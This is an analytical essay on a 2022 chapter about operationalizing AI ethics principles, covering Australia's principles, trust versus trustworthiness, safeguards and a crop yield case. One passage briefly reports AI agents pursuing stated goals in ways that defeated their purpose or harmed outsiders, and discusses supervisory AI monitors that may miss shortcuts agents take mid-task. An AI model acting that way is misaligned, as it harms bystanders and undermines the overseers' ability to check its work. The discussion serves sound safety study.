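# "AI and Ethics: Operationalizing Responsible AI" (Zhu, Xu, Lu, Governatori and Whittle, 2022)

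## The chapter and the gaps it found between ethics principles and engineering

*AI and Ethics: Operationalizing Responsible AI* is a book chapter about why published statements of AI ethics rarely change how engineers build AI systems, and what might help. Liming Zhu, Xiwei Xu, Qinghua Lu, Guido Governatori and Jon Whittle wrote it at Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Most of them are software engineering researchers. Zhu, Xu and Lu had worked on software architecture, privacy and machine learning over distributed data, and Whittle had worked on human values in software. Governatori studies how to represent legal rules formally. They posted a preprint on 19 May 2021, and Springer then published the chapter in *Humanity Driven AI* (2022), a fifteen-chapter collection edited by Fang Chen and Jianlong Zhou.

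Operationalizing a principle means turning it into things engineers can do and other people can check. The chapter uses "responsible AI" to mean designing, developing and validating AI systems so that they meet ethical and legal concerns. It uses "ethics" for both kinds of concern because it treats law as setting the minimum standard of behaviour and ethics the maximum.

Mittelstadt (2019) reported in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that at least 84 initiatives had published AI ethics principles, and by 2021 companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued nearly one hundred sets. Studies comparing these sets found broad agreement on a core that includes privacy, transparency and fairness. Zhu and colleagues start from the observation that this agreement does very little to make any given system trustworthy.

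### Australia's eight principles

They needed one list to work with, and they took the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019). These are voluntary, and there are eight of them:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing. AI systems should do people, society and the environment some good, and an organisation should count effects outside its own walls even when the system serves an internal purpose.
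- Human-centred values. Systems should respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy, which rules out deception, unfair manipulation and unjustified surveillance.
- Fairness. The people a system affects should be able to use it and have a say in it, and it should not discriminate unfairly against any of them.
- Privacy protection and security. Systems should protect personal data and withstand attack and misuse.
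- Reliability and safety. A system should keep doing what its makers intended, and they should test and monitor it to make sure.
- Transparency and explainability. People should be able to find out that they are dealing with an AI, or that one is significantly affecting them, and get a reasonable account of the outcome.
- Contestability. Anyone whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
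- Accountability. Identifiable people should answer for each phase of a system's life, and humans should keep oversight of it.

Zhu and colleagues call this list a "close-enough representation" of the many similar ones around the world, and they cite the mapping studies for support. The list was also a natural local choice because the discussion paper behind the national framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), was written at their own organisation, Data61. The list is a reasonable sample, though Zhu and colleagues note that it places autonomy within human-centred values, whereas a European Commission expert group made respect for human autonomy one of only four principles.

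The eight principles still stand in 2026, though more as a foundation than as the Australian Government's working advice. The government's page on the principles, updated on 2 December 2025, describes them in the past tense and directs businesses to newer guidance that "evolves" them. That guidance, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), sets out six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep human control. They condense the ten "guardrails" of a 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the government has since retired. The current web version of the guidance, the Australian Government's *Essential AI practices*, presents the practices as aligned with the eight principles, and the law firm White & Case reads the principles as underpinning the guidance (*Australia launches new AI guidance*).

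The Australian government still uses the eight principles. The Department of Finance maps its assurance practices for public agencies to each of them, and public servants can take a course on them, APS Academy's *AI Ethics Principles*. The privacy regulator's AI statement of October 2026 lists all eight under mandatory staff training, according to APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*. It is less clear how long voluntary instruments will remain central to policy. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes a speech by the prime minister on 15 July 2026 as a significant shift away from that approach.

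The six practices are all actions for an organisation to take, whereas most of the eight principles describe how a system should be. Zhu and colleagues had called for roughly this kind of shift in 2021.

### What earlier research left out

The chapter sorts earlier research into three groups, the first of which consists of lists of principles that a system should respect. A few writers also split the principles into guidelines for teams, organisations and industries. But a developer who reads that systems should be fair still doesn't know what to change in the code.

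Researchers who work on ethical algorithms start from the code. They take a property that can be defined mathematically, usually privacy or fairness, and build it in at some point along the pipeline. They may remove bias or personal detail from the data before training, put ethical constraints into the learning itself, adjust the finished model, or correct its predictions. Some of these methods come with theoretical guarantees, but the approach works for only a few properties. It is hard to imagine a mathematical proof that a system is contestable, for example. Zhu and colleagues add that people with little numeracy can't follow the methods, and that the methods aren't connected to the wider decisions around a system or to ordinary development work such as gathering requirements.

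Work on human values in software engineering comes closest to what the chapter calls for. It includes value-sensitive design, a family of methods that bring stakeholders' values into the design from the start, and methods for considering ethical questions throughout development. It also includes design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems, for qualities such as privacy and safety. The chapter offers only a thin criticism of this research, that some of it covers just a small subset of human values.

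Mittelstadt had criticized such methods more harshly. Researchers had mostly tried them in universities, which are more receptive to moral questions than companies. The methods bring values and stakeholders into the process, but they are poor at measuring how far the finished product reflects those values. They also cost money, because a firm has to consult stakeholders, employ an ethicist and settle disagreements, and it may drop all of this under commercial pressure.

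Zhu and colleagues identify three gaps from this survey. The first is a confusion between trustworthiness, which is how a system actually behaves, and trust, which is a particular person's estimate of its trustworthiness. They argue that researchers who confuse the two overlook what it takes to earn trust.

### Why principles have so few methods behind them

The second gap is the absence of systematic methods for applying principles. Zhu and colleagues draw much of their explanation from Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine. AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which have had real influence on medical practice. Mittelstadt found that the medical principles depend on supports that AI development lacks.

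Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Balancing public and commercial interests is therefore competitive in AI development, whereas in medicine it is closer to cooperative. Doctors also have a long shared professional history. The American Medical Association's code dates to 1847, and scandals have since reshaped medical norms. Atrocities in Nazi Germany led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee syphilis study was among the abuses behind the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers come from many disciplines with no such common history, and they may never learn how their choices affected people.

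Medicine also has ethics committees, professional boards and accumulated precedents that translate a phrase like "respect for autonomy" into hospital practice. Mittelstadt's argument challenges operationalization most strongly at this translation step. Words such as "fairness" have several reasonable meanings that conflict, so each step from principle to norm to technical requirement involves another moral choice. Agreement on the principle does not justify that choice, and two teams committed to fairness can build systems that treat the same applicant differently.

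Software engineers also face weaker sanctions than doctors, who can lose their licence to practise. An engineer expelled from a professional association can generally carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of codes of conduct in general, which found an effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations embedded the code in their culture and actively enforced it. He therefore suggests licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for policing. He wants an ethics of businesses as well as of individual professionals, and he wants people to treat ethics as a continuing process in which disagreement is normal.

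A published reply defends principles without denying much of this. It grants that they are of limited use as a starting point for detailed rules, because translating them is slow and contentious, but argues that they also shape a profession's culture. Medical culture was once closer to "doctor knows best" than to respect for patient autonomy, and stating the new principle, broad as it was, helped to change that. Culture matters because rules don't cover every case, and because people follow rules better when they believe in them. A physician who has absorbed respect for autonomy makes sure that the patient understands the options, instead of doing only the minimum that the consent rules require. The reply therefore recommends principles alongside regulation, each reinforcing the other.

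The two positions are closer than they look, since Mittelstadt's own evidence is that codes work when culture and enforcement support them. The reply gives no example from outside an established profession. Medical culture shifted inside institutions that could discipline a doctor, and AI development lacks such institutions. It is still unclear whether principles can change a culture without them, and recent figures aren't encouraging. The law firm Maddocks cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance but only 29% had implemented responsible practices.

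Zhu and colleagues also say that the field had focused too narrowly on using mathematical guarantees to turn ethical principles into verifiable properties of the product, and had not systematically explored what development processes could contribute. Processes can improve the system itself and produce evidence that a farmer or a regulator can judge.

This diagnosis is fair as a description of work on ethical algorithms. It fits the rest of the literature less well, because value-sensitive design and related approaches, which the chapter has just listed, are already process methods. The chapter also gives no count of studies to show how lopsided the field was. Its diagnosis is milder than that of Mittelstadt, who traced the trouble to incentives and law. Better processes help developers who don't know what to do, but they don't by themselves give anyone a reason to do it, and a firm that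 drops an ethicist when money is tight can drop a review board for the same reason.

### Whether full specification is impossible

The third gap concerns what sets AI apart from other software. Following the Australian framework, Zhu and colleagues define AI as a family of related technologies that work through problems on their own and carry out tasks in pursuit of "defined objectives", sometimes with no person telling them how. They add that AI has a kind of agency, because it acts independently, learns so that it can react to unforeseen changes, and interacts with other agents, human or artificial. They therefore conclude that it "would be impossible (not simply hard)" to specify accurately and completely all of a system's goals, unwanted side effects and constraints at the finest level of detail. They identify this under-specification with the value alignment problem, the problem of ensuring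 that a system optimising the objective its makers gave it produces what people want in all respects.

The inference fails as it stands, because even when a system chooses its own steps, somebody may still be able to write down its goal and limits. The definition the chapter cites itself refers to defined objectives. A chess program picks its moves without human guidance, yet a page or two of rules states its goal and every constraint on its play. The phrase about the finest level of detail also makes the claim too easy to satisfy, since nobody can list in advance every movement a plumber will make. A customer doesn't need that list, but does need a coarser instruction, such as leaving the neighbour's pipes alone, to cover the cases that come up.

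The argument from autonomy to incompleteness needs a further premise, about the world or about people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) takes one about the world from the economics of contracts. Some terms are too expensive to enforce and some information arrives only after signing, so economists study how to write good incomplete contracts, often with renegotiation planned from the outset. The paper argues that perfectly specifying a reward function, the score a system learns to maximise, is likewise "routinely not possible", and that designers should plan for a lasting divergence between what the system pursues and what people want. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) says that a complete specification would require an optimal action and reward for every possible pair of input and output, and calls this "practically infeasible". "Routinely" and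 "practically" are rightly weaker than "impossible", because the evidence concerns the complexity of the world and the limits of foresight.

The premise about people can lead to a real impossibility. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates a normative problem (what the target should be) from an epistemic one (what people in fact want, and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic one (the target moves). On the normative problem, it cites Eckersley's 2018 use of theorems from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to show that no single objective can satisfy all reasonable requirements. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites a 2018 result that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, so designers cannot simply infer the target from what people do. But none of this depends on autonomy. Eckersley's point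 would also hold if a clerk allocated hospital beds by hand using a fixed formula.

There are also formal results about AI. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reports proofs by Yao, including one that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. This is hardness in the technical sense, but it concerns checking a system against a specification, not writing one. *The Specification Trap* blames closure, the practice of fixing a specification and not reopening it, and explicitly does not deny that values can be formally represented.

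The difference barely affects the chapter's practical advice. If specifications are incomplete for any reason, a mathematical guarantee covers only what they include, so Zhu and colleagues are right to want continuous validation and monitoring after release as well. But the stronger wording makes work on better specifications look futile. They clearly don't think it is, since they recommend broader specifications a few lines later.

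Five years later, Zhu made a better argument, which no longer appeals to the definition of AI, in CSIRO's *The decades-old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (17 August 2026). The article followed several incidents in which AI agents pursued a stated goal in ways that defeated its purpose or harmed outsiders. Zhu writes that more rules may help, but that nobody can foresee every route open to a capable agent, and that even a clear rule works only if the system can tell which situations it covers. The point about foresight is the incomplete-contract argument in everyday language. The point about recognizing situations goes beyond the chapter, because it means that even a complete set of rules could fail if the system misreads its situation.

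A bad strategy is hard to anticipate but much easier to recognise in a written plan, so Zhu proposes a supervisory AI, along the lines of a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It would have an agent explain its plan before acting, and a human or another AI would inspect the plan. This helps only when the plan contains the objectionable step, and an agent that finds a shortcut halfway through won't have listed it. The supervisor can also be wrong, so Zhu and his colleagues at CSIRO envisage combining AI supervisors with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. In 2021 they had already written that no safeguard could guarantee a good outcome alone, and had relied heavily on monitoring after deployment to catch what the others missed. By 2026 Zhu was also asking who should control the supervisor, and whether a country can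 risk leaving that to an overseas provider.

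## How the chapter separates trust from trustworthiness

Zhu and colleagues treat trust and trustworthiness as two probabilities, so one can ask how far apart they are. Trust is a person's current estimate of the probability that someone or something will later behave as that person prefers, and trustworthiness is the actual probability. These definitions come from political science, where Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, proposed them for trust in anything from a friend to a government or a car. (The chapter cites a later version of the paper.)

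In the chapter's formula, A is the truster, B is the trustee (here an AI system) and X is the behaviour that A prefers. X can be the system's intended task, a constraint such as keeping data private, or what the chapter calls meta-level behaviour, such as explaining a decision. P_B is the real probability that B will show X at time t₁, and P_A is A's estimate of P_B at an earlier time, t₀. Both range from 0 to 1. The subscripts i, j and k identify the particular truster, trustee and behaviour.

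Bauer refers to A's preferences rather than A's interests because we still feel betrayed when a friend lies to us for our own good. Trust belongs to A and trustworthiness to B, so either can change without the other changing.

### From a probability to a decision

People usually talk about trust as all or nothing, so Zhu and colleagues add a threshold to the definition. Once P_A passes a certain level, A relies on the system and accepts the harm if it fails. Bauer treats this step as a decision that follows from trust, and gives the example of lending someone 20 euros when the estimate is above 0.7.

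The chapter doesn't specify the threshold, but elementary decision theory suggests one. Suppose A gains G when the system behaves well and loses L when it doesn't. Relying on the system benefits A on average if P_A × G is greater than (1 − P_A) × L, or equivalently, if P_A is greater than L / (G + L). This threshold rises as the loss from failure increases.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system forecasts a shop's weekly sales and gives a useful forecast in 80% of weeks, so P_B is 0.8. Maria thinks the figure is 95% and Tom thinks it is 60%. A good forecast saves either of them 1,000 dollars and a bad one costs 3,000, so the threshold for using the system is 0.75. Maria uses it and Tom doesn't. Maria's overestimate does no harm, because an accurate estimate would have led to the same choice, but Tom gives up an average of 200 dollars a week. Before Christmas, a bad forecast costs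 9,000 dollars, which raises the threshold to 0.9. Maria keeps using the system and now loses an average of 1,000 dollars a week. Tom still doesn't use it, which is now the right choice, although he reaches it by underestimating the system's accuracy.

So a mistaken estimate causes harm when the threshold falls between the estimate and the true value. The same mistake can be harmless in one use of a system and harmful in another.

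### The distinction applied to three principles

Zhu and colleagues ask about trustworthiness and trust separately for the eight Australian principles. Their questions for three of them are roughly these:

| Principle | Trustworthiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Did the developers build the data, algorithms, models, predictions and overall design with measurable fairness constraints in mind? | Does the truster understand how the system meets those constraints, and find the organisation, its process and society's safeguards trustworthy? |
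| Transparency and explainability | Can stakeholders inspect and understand the requirements, data, models, decisions and source code? | Does the truster believe that they can understand this material, or that a trustworthy third party or a regulator can do it for them? |
| Contestability | Is there a timely process for challenging the system's use or output, at the level of a decision, a group or society? | Does the truster believe that the process is timely and that trustworthy people run it? |

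The trust column goes beyond the definition, in which B is the AI system, by including the truster's judgement of an organisation, a development process and the law. This is realistic, since most people can't assess a model and have to go by who made it. But it means that what people report as trust in a system is partly trust in other things, so subtracting it from the system's trustworthiness doesn't show how wrong people are about the system.

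The trustworthiness column isn't fully objective either. Whether source code is understandable depends on who is reading it. A company passes the contestability question by specifying a process, even if no one ever gets a decision changed through it.

### Who needs what evidence

The chapter gives four reasons why someone's estimate of a system's trustworthiness may differ from its actual trustworthiness. The person may lack the numeracy to follow the evidence. They bring earlier beliefs and experiences to the judgment. They have their own preferences about how the system should behave and what counts as a good explanation. They also see only some of what the system does.

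The point about preferences differs from the others because it describes a disagreement that better evidence won't resolve. If a patient mainly wants privacy and a doctor mainly wants accuracy, they are estimating the probabilities of different behaviours, so they can disagree about whether to trust the system and both be right.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish six types of truster: the developers of AI algorithms, the developers of whole AI systems, professional users, the people a system affects, regulators and certifiers, and the general public. An AI expert can assess an algorithm directly, but access to it is of no use to most of the public. A system developer may understand the algorithm and its data but be unable to evaluate the bias in them.

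The chapter's rules for presenting evidence follow from these differences. Developers should consider whether people have the technical ability, time and resources to assess the evidence. Third parties should be able to examine it on other people's behalf. A wide range of people should have "standing", a legal term for the right to bring a complaint, so that they can examine a single decision or a system's effects on a group or on society. Developers should present both product and process safeguards in a form that suits each audience, and should help people learn about AI in general, including its uncertainties, its effect on jobs and the laws that govern it.

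The remaining two rules concern the balance between product and process. Engineers should emphasise evidence about the product, such as error rates for different groups, when they can define a principle, quantify it and technically assure it. When they can't, they should emphasise the process. For example, nobody has a convincing score for respecting human values, but a company can show whom it consulted and how it settled conflicts among those people.

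This advice is sensible for someone who has to produce evidence, but less helpful to someone who has to judge it. A record of consultation shows that the developers made an effort. It should raise P_A only if systems developed with such consultation behave better, and the chapter offers no data on whether they do.

### Does the system itself matter much?

Zhu and colleagues also write that the characteristics of a specific AI system play only a "minor role" in trust. If so, engineers could greatly improve a system and hardly anyone would trust it more. The claim rests on a national survey that Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis reported in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

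The researchers, who were at the University of Queensland and worked with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed 2,575 Australians between 24 June and 21 July 2020. The sample matched the population on age, gender and state. For some questions, they randomly assigned people to answer about AI in general or one of four uses: diagnosing disease, evaluating employees, predicting crime and choosing investments. Only 31% were willing to trust AI in general, and 27% were willing to trust the specific uses.

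Lockey and colleagues then used path analysis, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is linked to an outcome. Trust was most strongly linked to the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate (coefficient 0.50), followed by the feeling that AI's impact is uncertain (−0.20), the belief that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates (0.17) and familiarity with AI (0.13).

This list includes no characteristics of particular systems because the researchers didn't test any. The closest variable was whether respondents answered about AI in general instead of a specific use, which had a coefficient of 0.03. The measure of trust already included beliefs about whether AI systems are accurate and ethically designed, so those beliefs couldn't appear as causes of trust. Respondents also read only short descriptions of types of system, and nobody compared a good system with a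 bad one.

So the survey doesn't support the "minor role" claim, and some of its other answers are evidence against it. For each of eight groups of practices, including technical robustness, privacy and fairness, between 83% and 91% of respondents said that it was highly important for their trust. These answers are about systems, but they are weak evidence, since people will call almost anything important if asked.

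Much the same team later ran a far larger survey, which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). It included more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 36% in Australia. The Australian figure isn't directly comparable with those from 2020 because the two surveys covered different uses of AI.

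Institutions again had the strongest link to trust, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for perceived risks. But Gillespie and colleagues had widened the institutional factor to include confidence that companies, governments and other bodies will develop and use AI in the public interest. That confidence is already quite close to trust in AI, so a strong link is not surprising. Their measure of trust also still included perceived trustworthiness.

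People's trust in AI depends somewhat on what it is used for. In the global survey, 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42% in human resources, though Gillespie and colleagues suggest that healthcare's lead comes partly from people's trust in doctors.

The changes over time are harder to interpret because AI systems became much more capable between 2022 and 2024. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56% by 2024, and the share willing to rely on them fell from 52% to 43%. Gillespie and colleagues think people probably learned more about AI's limitations by using it. If so, they were responding to what the systems were like, and the drop doesn't show that trust is unrelated to quality.

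The surveys support the narrower claim that people's views of laws and institutions correlate with their views of AI as a whole. They provide little evidence about why a radiologist trusts or distrusts a program after a year of daily use.

### Measuring what nobody can fully specify

The chapter's own theory also leaves P_B unclear. P_B is the probability of the preferred behaviour, but Zhu and colleagues hold that nobody can completely specify what people want from an AI system.

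Engineers can still measure part of a system's trustworthiness. If a system meets its written privacy and accuracy requirements in 95% of cases (another invented number), the probability that it meets them and also does everything else people want is at most 95%, and may be much lower. Such test results therefore give an upper limit on trustworthiness, and anyone who mistakes that limit for the actual figure will trust the system too much.

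Bauer adds that one can measure trustworthiness only after the trustee has acted. Before then, developers have to extrapolate from earlier behaviour.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, say that a person always trusts an AI system to keep a particular "contract", meaning some stated or implied behaviour, and that any discussion of trust should make the contract explicit. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Broad trust involves many contracts, and each needs its own test. The test data must represent the cases the system will handle, those cases mustn't shift much over time, and the measurement must capture what the contract is about. The last condition is hard to meet for fairness, because no system can satisfy all of its formal measures.

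This approach gives no single number for a system's trustworthiness. That is a small loss, since the questions in the chapter already differ from principle to principle. In return, the chapter would include a clear statement of what the evidence leaves out.

### Vulnerability and good will

Jacovi and colleagues also think that, besides making an estimate, a person who trusts a system must accept being vulnerable to what it does. An outside expert with nothing at stake can inspect a credit-scoring model and correctly conclude that it is reliable without trusting it. The loan officer who relies on the score does trust the model, because a wrong score may lead to a bad loan.

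For Bauer, people accept vulnerability when they make the decision that comes after trust. The disagreement is partly about words, and the chapter's threshold allows for both trust and the later decision, but it affects how one reads the surveys. Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. In their survey, 58% of respondents saw AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them. The 58% figure is closer to what the chapter means by trust, while the 46% figure is closer to the decision to rely on a system, which also depends on what people stand to lose.

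A deeper objection is that trust, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes it, involves vulnerability to betrayal, and a car that breaks down doesn't betray its driver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether trustworthy people must also have a certain motive, such as caring about the person who trusts them. Nickel (2017) points out that many explanations of social behaviour use a different concept from the "genuine trust" of moral philosophers. The chapter's probability is clearly the kind of concept those explanations use.

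The two concepts can give opposite results when applied to monitoring. The chapter recommends continuous monitoring, which should make good behaviour more likely and so justify a higher P_A. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, perhaps beyond some point, the more closely we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them. For example, a parent who tracks a teenager's phone may be very sure where the teenager is, yet trust the teenager less.

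The probability seems good enough for the AI system itself, since we don't owe software the benefit of the doubt. It fits the people behind the system less well, because someone who trusts a team for seeming to care isn't only estimating an error rate. The chapter's trust questions are partly about those people, and in its crop yield project the farmers' trust in the research team mattered a good deal.

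### Raising trust without earning it

Evidence that suits an audience could also be a good way to manipulate them. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when it results from the system's trustworthiness, and unwarranted otherwise. In their example, users who trust a system because its polished interface looks professional will go on trusting it when its predictions get worse.

Explanations can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct, which is almost exactly P_A. The participants saw the answer with an explanation the model had written. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

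With the models' ordinary explanations, people were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would assign the higher probability to the correct one only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities did so 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had information that their explanations didn't convey.

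In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at picking out the correct ones. The researchers then reanalysed the same responses, keeping only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. People's estimates were more accurate in those cases. The reanalysis involved no new participants, but it suggests that the way developers present evidence can improve people's judgement as well as distort it.

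Zhu and colleagues answer the worry about manipulation by saying that the evidence is meant to make people's estimates more accurate, which for a bad system means lowering trust. This is the right aim, but they don't always keep to it. Their summary recommends "trust-enhancing mechanisms", and none of their rules requires developers to check whether anyone's estimate has become more accurate. Their advice to make people more familiar with AI is especially doubtful as a way to improve accuracy, because in both surveys people who knew more about AI tended to trust AI in general more, whatever the quality of the particular system in front of them.

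Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that could fill this gap. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and then measure trust again. If people who see a company's tailored evidence trust a worse version as much as the original, the evidence isn't informing their trust.

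## Product and process safeguards, and the crop yield project

Zhu and colleagues sort the eight principles by how an engineer can work on them. Wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety resemble what software engineers call non-functional requirements, which concern how well a system does its job. Engineers already have a routine for these requirements, which is to write them down early, choose a design known to help, and test the result. The routine fits security, reliability and safety best, because researchers on dependable computing have studied them thoroughly. Privacy isn't on the standard list of software qualities, but laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have pushed engineers to treat it as one.

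Transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability are governance matters. Each requires the system, or the organisation behind it, to provide something specific, such as a button for asking why a decision was made or a process for complaints.

Later, the chapter sorts the principles into three groups instead of two. Wellbeing and human-centred values become functional requirements, meaning things the system has to do, and Zhu and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish whether a system fulfils them adequately. They don't explain the change, and the new label is puzzling because functional requirements, such as whether an app can export a spreadsheet, are normally the easiest kind to check. But the later grouping is more useful because it separates fairness and privacy, which engineers can partly measure, from wellbeing, where the main difficulty is agreeing on a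 measure.

### What the safeguards do

For each principle, Zhu and colleagues list product mechanisms, which are safeguards in the system itself, and process mechanisms, which are safeguards in how people build and run it.

For the product, the team first defines fairness, for example as equal error rates for two groups, and states what it will give up to achieve it. The team can then apply fairness methods at any stage from the data to the final decisions. It also keeps checking after release, because a model that treated last year's applicants fairly may not do so this year. The process safeguards cover who decides when fairness conflicts with accuracy or profit, or when two measures of fairness conflict. The chapter suggests assigned roles, regular team meetings (called "ceremonies" in agile development), an organisation-level board, and licensed developers. A board could refuse a profitable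 but unfair model more easily than a developer with a deadline could.

The product mechanisms for privacy and security are mostly architectures and algorithms. Federated learning trains a shared model from updates computed where the data is stored, so nobody has to pool the raw data. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise so that the result hardly depends on any one record. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. On the process side, people have to define what counts as private and decide what they will give up for privacy.

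For accountability, the system records which data, code and model version were used for each decision, and links them to a responsible person or organisation. The matching process manages each kind of material throughout its life, so that somebody answers for a dataset from collection to deletion. Each works poorly without the other, because somebody must answer for a mistake and may need the records to find it.

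The process entries lack detail, despite the chapter's call for more attention to process. The entries for six of the eight principles use nearly the same words about roles, ceremonies and organisational culture, without explaining how a meeting about privacy should differ from one about reliability. The product entries are more useful because most name techniques that an engineer can look up.

Since no single mechanism is enough, Zhu and colleagues rely on monitoring after deployment to catch the remaining side effects early. They want stakeholders to choose the level of impact that triggers a new validation.

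There is little evidence about how well such monitoring works. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, of which 78 presented an approach or a tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live production, while 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations and 45 gave no formal evaluation. Existing tools mostly automate detecting problems, but people still do much of the investigating and fixing, so an alert is of little use unless somebody has the time and authority to act on it.

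### How to settle a trade-off

The chapter calls for a trade-off process under five of the principles but never describes one. If a stronger privacy guarantee lowers accuracy by five points, for example, a team that has read the chapter would know to discuss the trade-off but would have little guidance on how to resolve it.

Other CSIRO researchers took this up later, with Lu as a co-author. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu catalogued ten interactions between aspects such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability in *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023). Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues then compared five ways of dealing with these interactions in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024).

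The crudest way to handle a trade-off is to let one aspect override the other. A more careful team can accept some harm to one aspect to reduce a risk, and then limit that harm. For example, a bank might collect face images to keep impostors out of accounts, and add extra security to protect the images. Teams can also chart the options during design. In an illustration for a bank's login system, a deep neural network is 5% more accurate than an older statistical model but harder to explain, and adding face images to voice recordings raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy.

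Another method gives each option a score for each aspect and adds the scores up using weights:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights sum to 1.

Suppose that model A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for explainability, and model B scores 0.8 and 0.7 (these numbers are invented). With equal weights, B scores 0.75 overall and A scores 0.65. A scores higher only if accuracy has more than 0.75 of the total weight. The calculation lets the team state a disagreement precisely, but they still have to agree on the weights and on what a score of 0.7 for explainability means.

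The last method comes from bioethics and sets six conditions for overriding one aspect in favour of another. The favoured aspect must have the stronger justification, and the trade-off must have a realistic chance of achieving its purpose. There must be no morally preferable alternative. The team must infringe the other aspect as little as possible, minimise the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially. Under these conditions, a bank could not collect face images if voice recordings were enough. Sanderson and colleagues accept that the conditions don't produce agreement, because one team may aim for the greatest total benefit and another for the greatest benefit to the worst-off. They think no approach suits every organisation, so they recommend that teams look for tensions at the start, set priorities, and document their reasons.

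*FAIRPLAI* (2025) proposes making the trade-offs between fairness, privacy and accuracy explicit and letting stakeholders choose between them. Some of these conflicts may be less severe than they appear. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes causal methods that block only the unfair routes by which a sensitive attribute affects a prediction, so the model keeps more of the useful information. These methods still require someone to decide which routes are unfair.

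### The crop yield project

Zhu and colleagues give only one example, a project of their own that used machine learning to improve a model for predicting crop yields. The previous model relied on expert knowledge and was already part of a commercial product. The new one had to work both in the region where the team collected its data and in significantly different regions.

Three groups took part. The technical team, from a research organisation, built the system and coordinated the training. The other two groups were farmers who contributed data and farmers who used the finished model to forecast their yields.

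The project combined commercial satellite data with data from different farms, most of which belonged to individual farmers. Training began on a local server so that the farm data stayed there. The local model then went to a central server, which combined it with others into a global model. *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems* (Lo, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual version of this cycle, in which the server sends the global model back for another round of local training, repeating this until the model stops improving. In the crop yield project, farmers then ran the global model to get their forecasts.

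The chapter gives two reasons for using federated learning: farmers owned the data, and the data varied from farm to farm. The second reason is doubtful. Lo and colleagues, who included Lu, Zhu and Xu, had listed this kind of variation among the main difficulties of federated learning. The variation can make the global model less accurate. The usual remedy is to pool the data and shuffle it, which federated learning rules out.

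Zhu and colleagues assessed the finished project against the principles but left out reliability and safety. They therefore give no figures for the accuracy of the forecasts, which farmers would probably want to know first.

On wellbeing, the team had set high-level goals without metrics and hadn't looked at effects outside the project. It had considered possible misuse of the farmers' data but not of the predictions.

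The team did more on fairness. It used counterfactual analysis, which tests how a prediction would change if one variable were different, to look for hidden variables behind differences in yield. It separated wheat from barley and split the data by paddock and region, because these attributes can stand in for sensitive ones. Two team members built fairness-aware models in parallel as a process check. The team also used attributes that farmers would understand, hoping this would help them trust that the model was fair, but it never explicitly explained the fairness work to them. The chapter doesn't identify which farmers an unfair model might have harmed, or report whether the two parallel models agreed.

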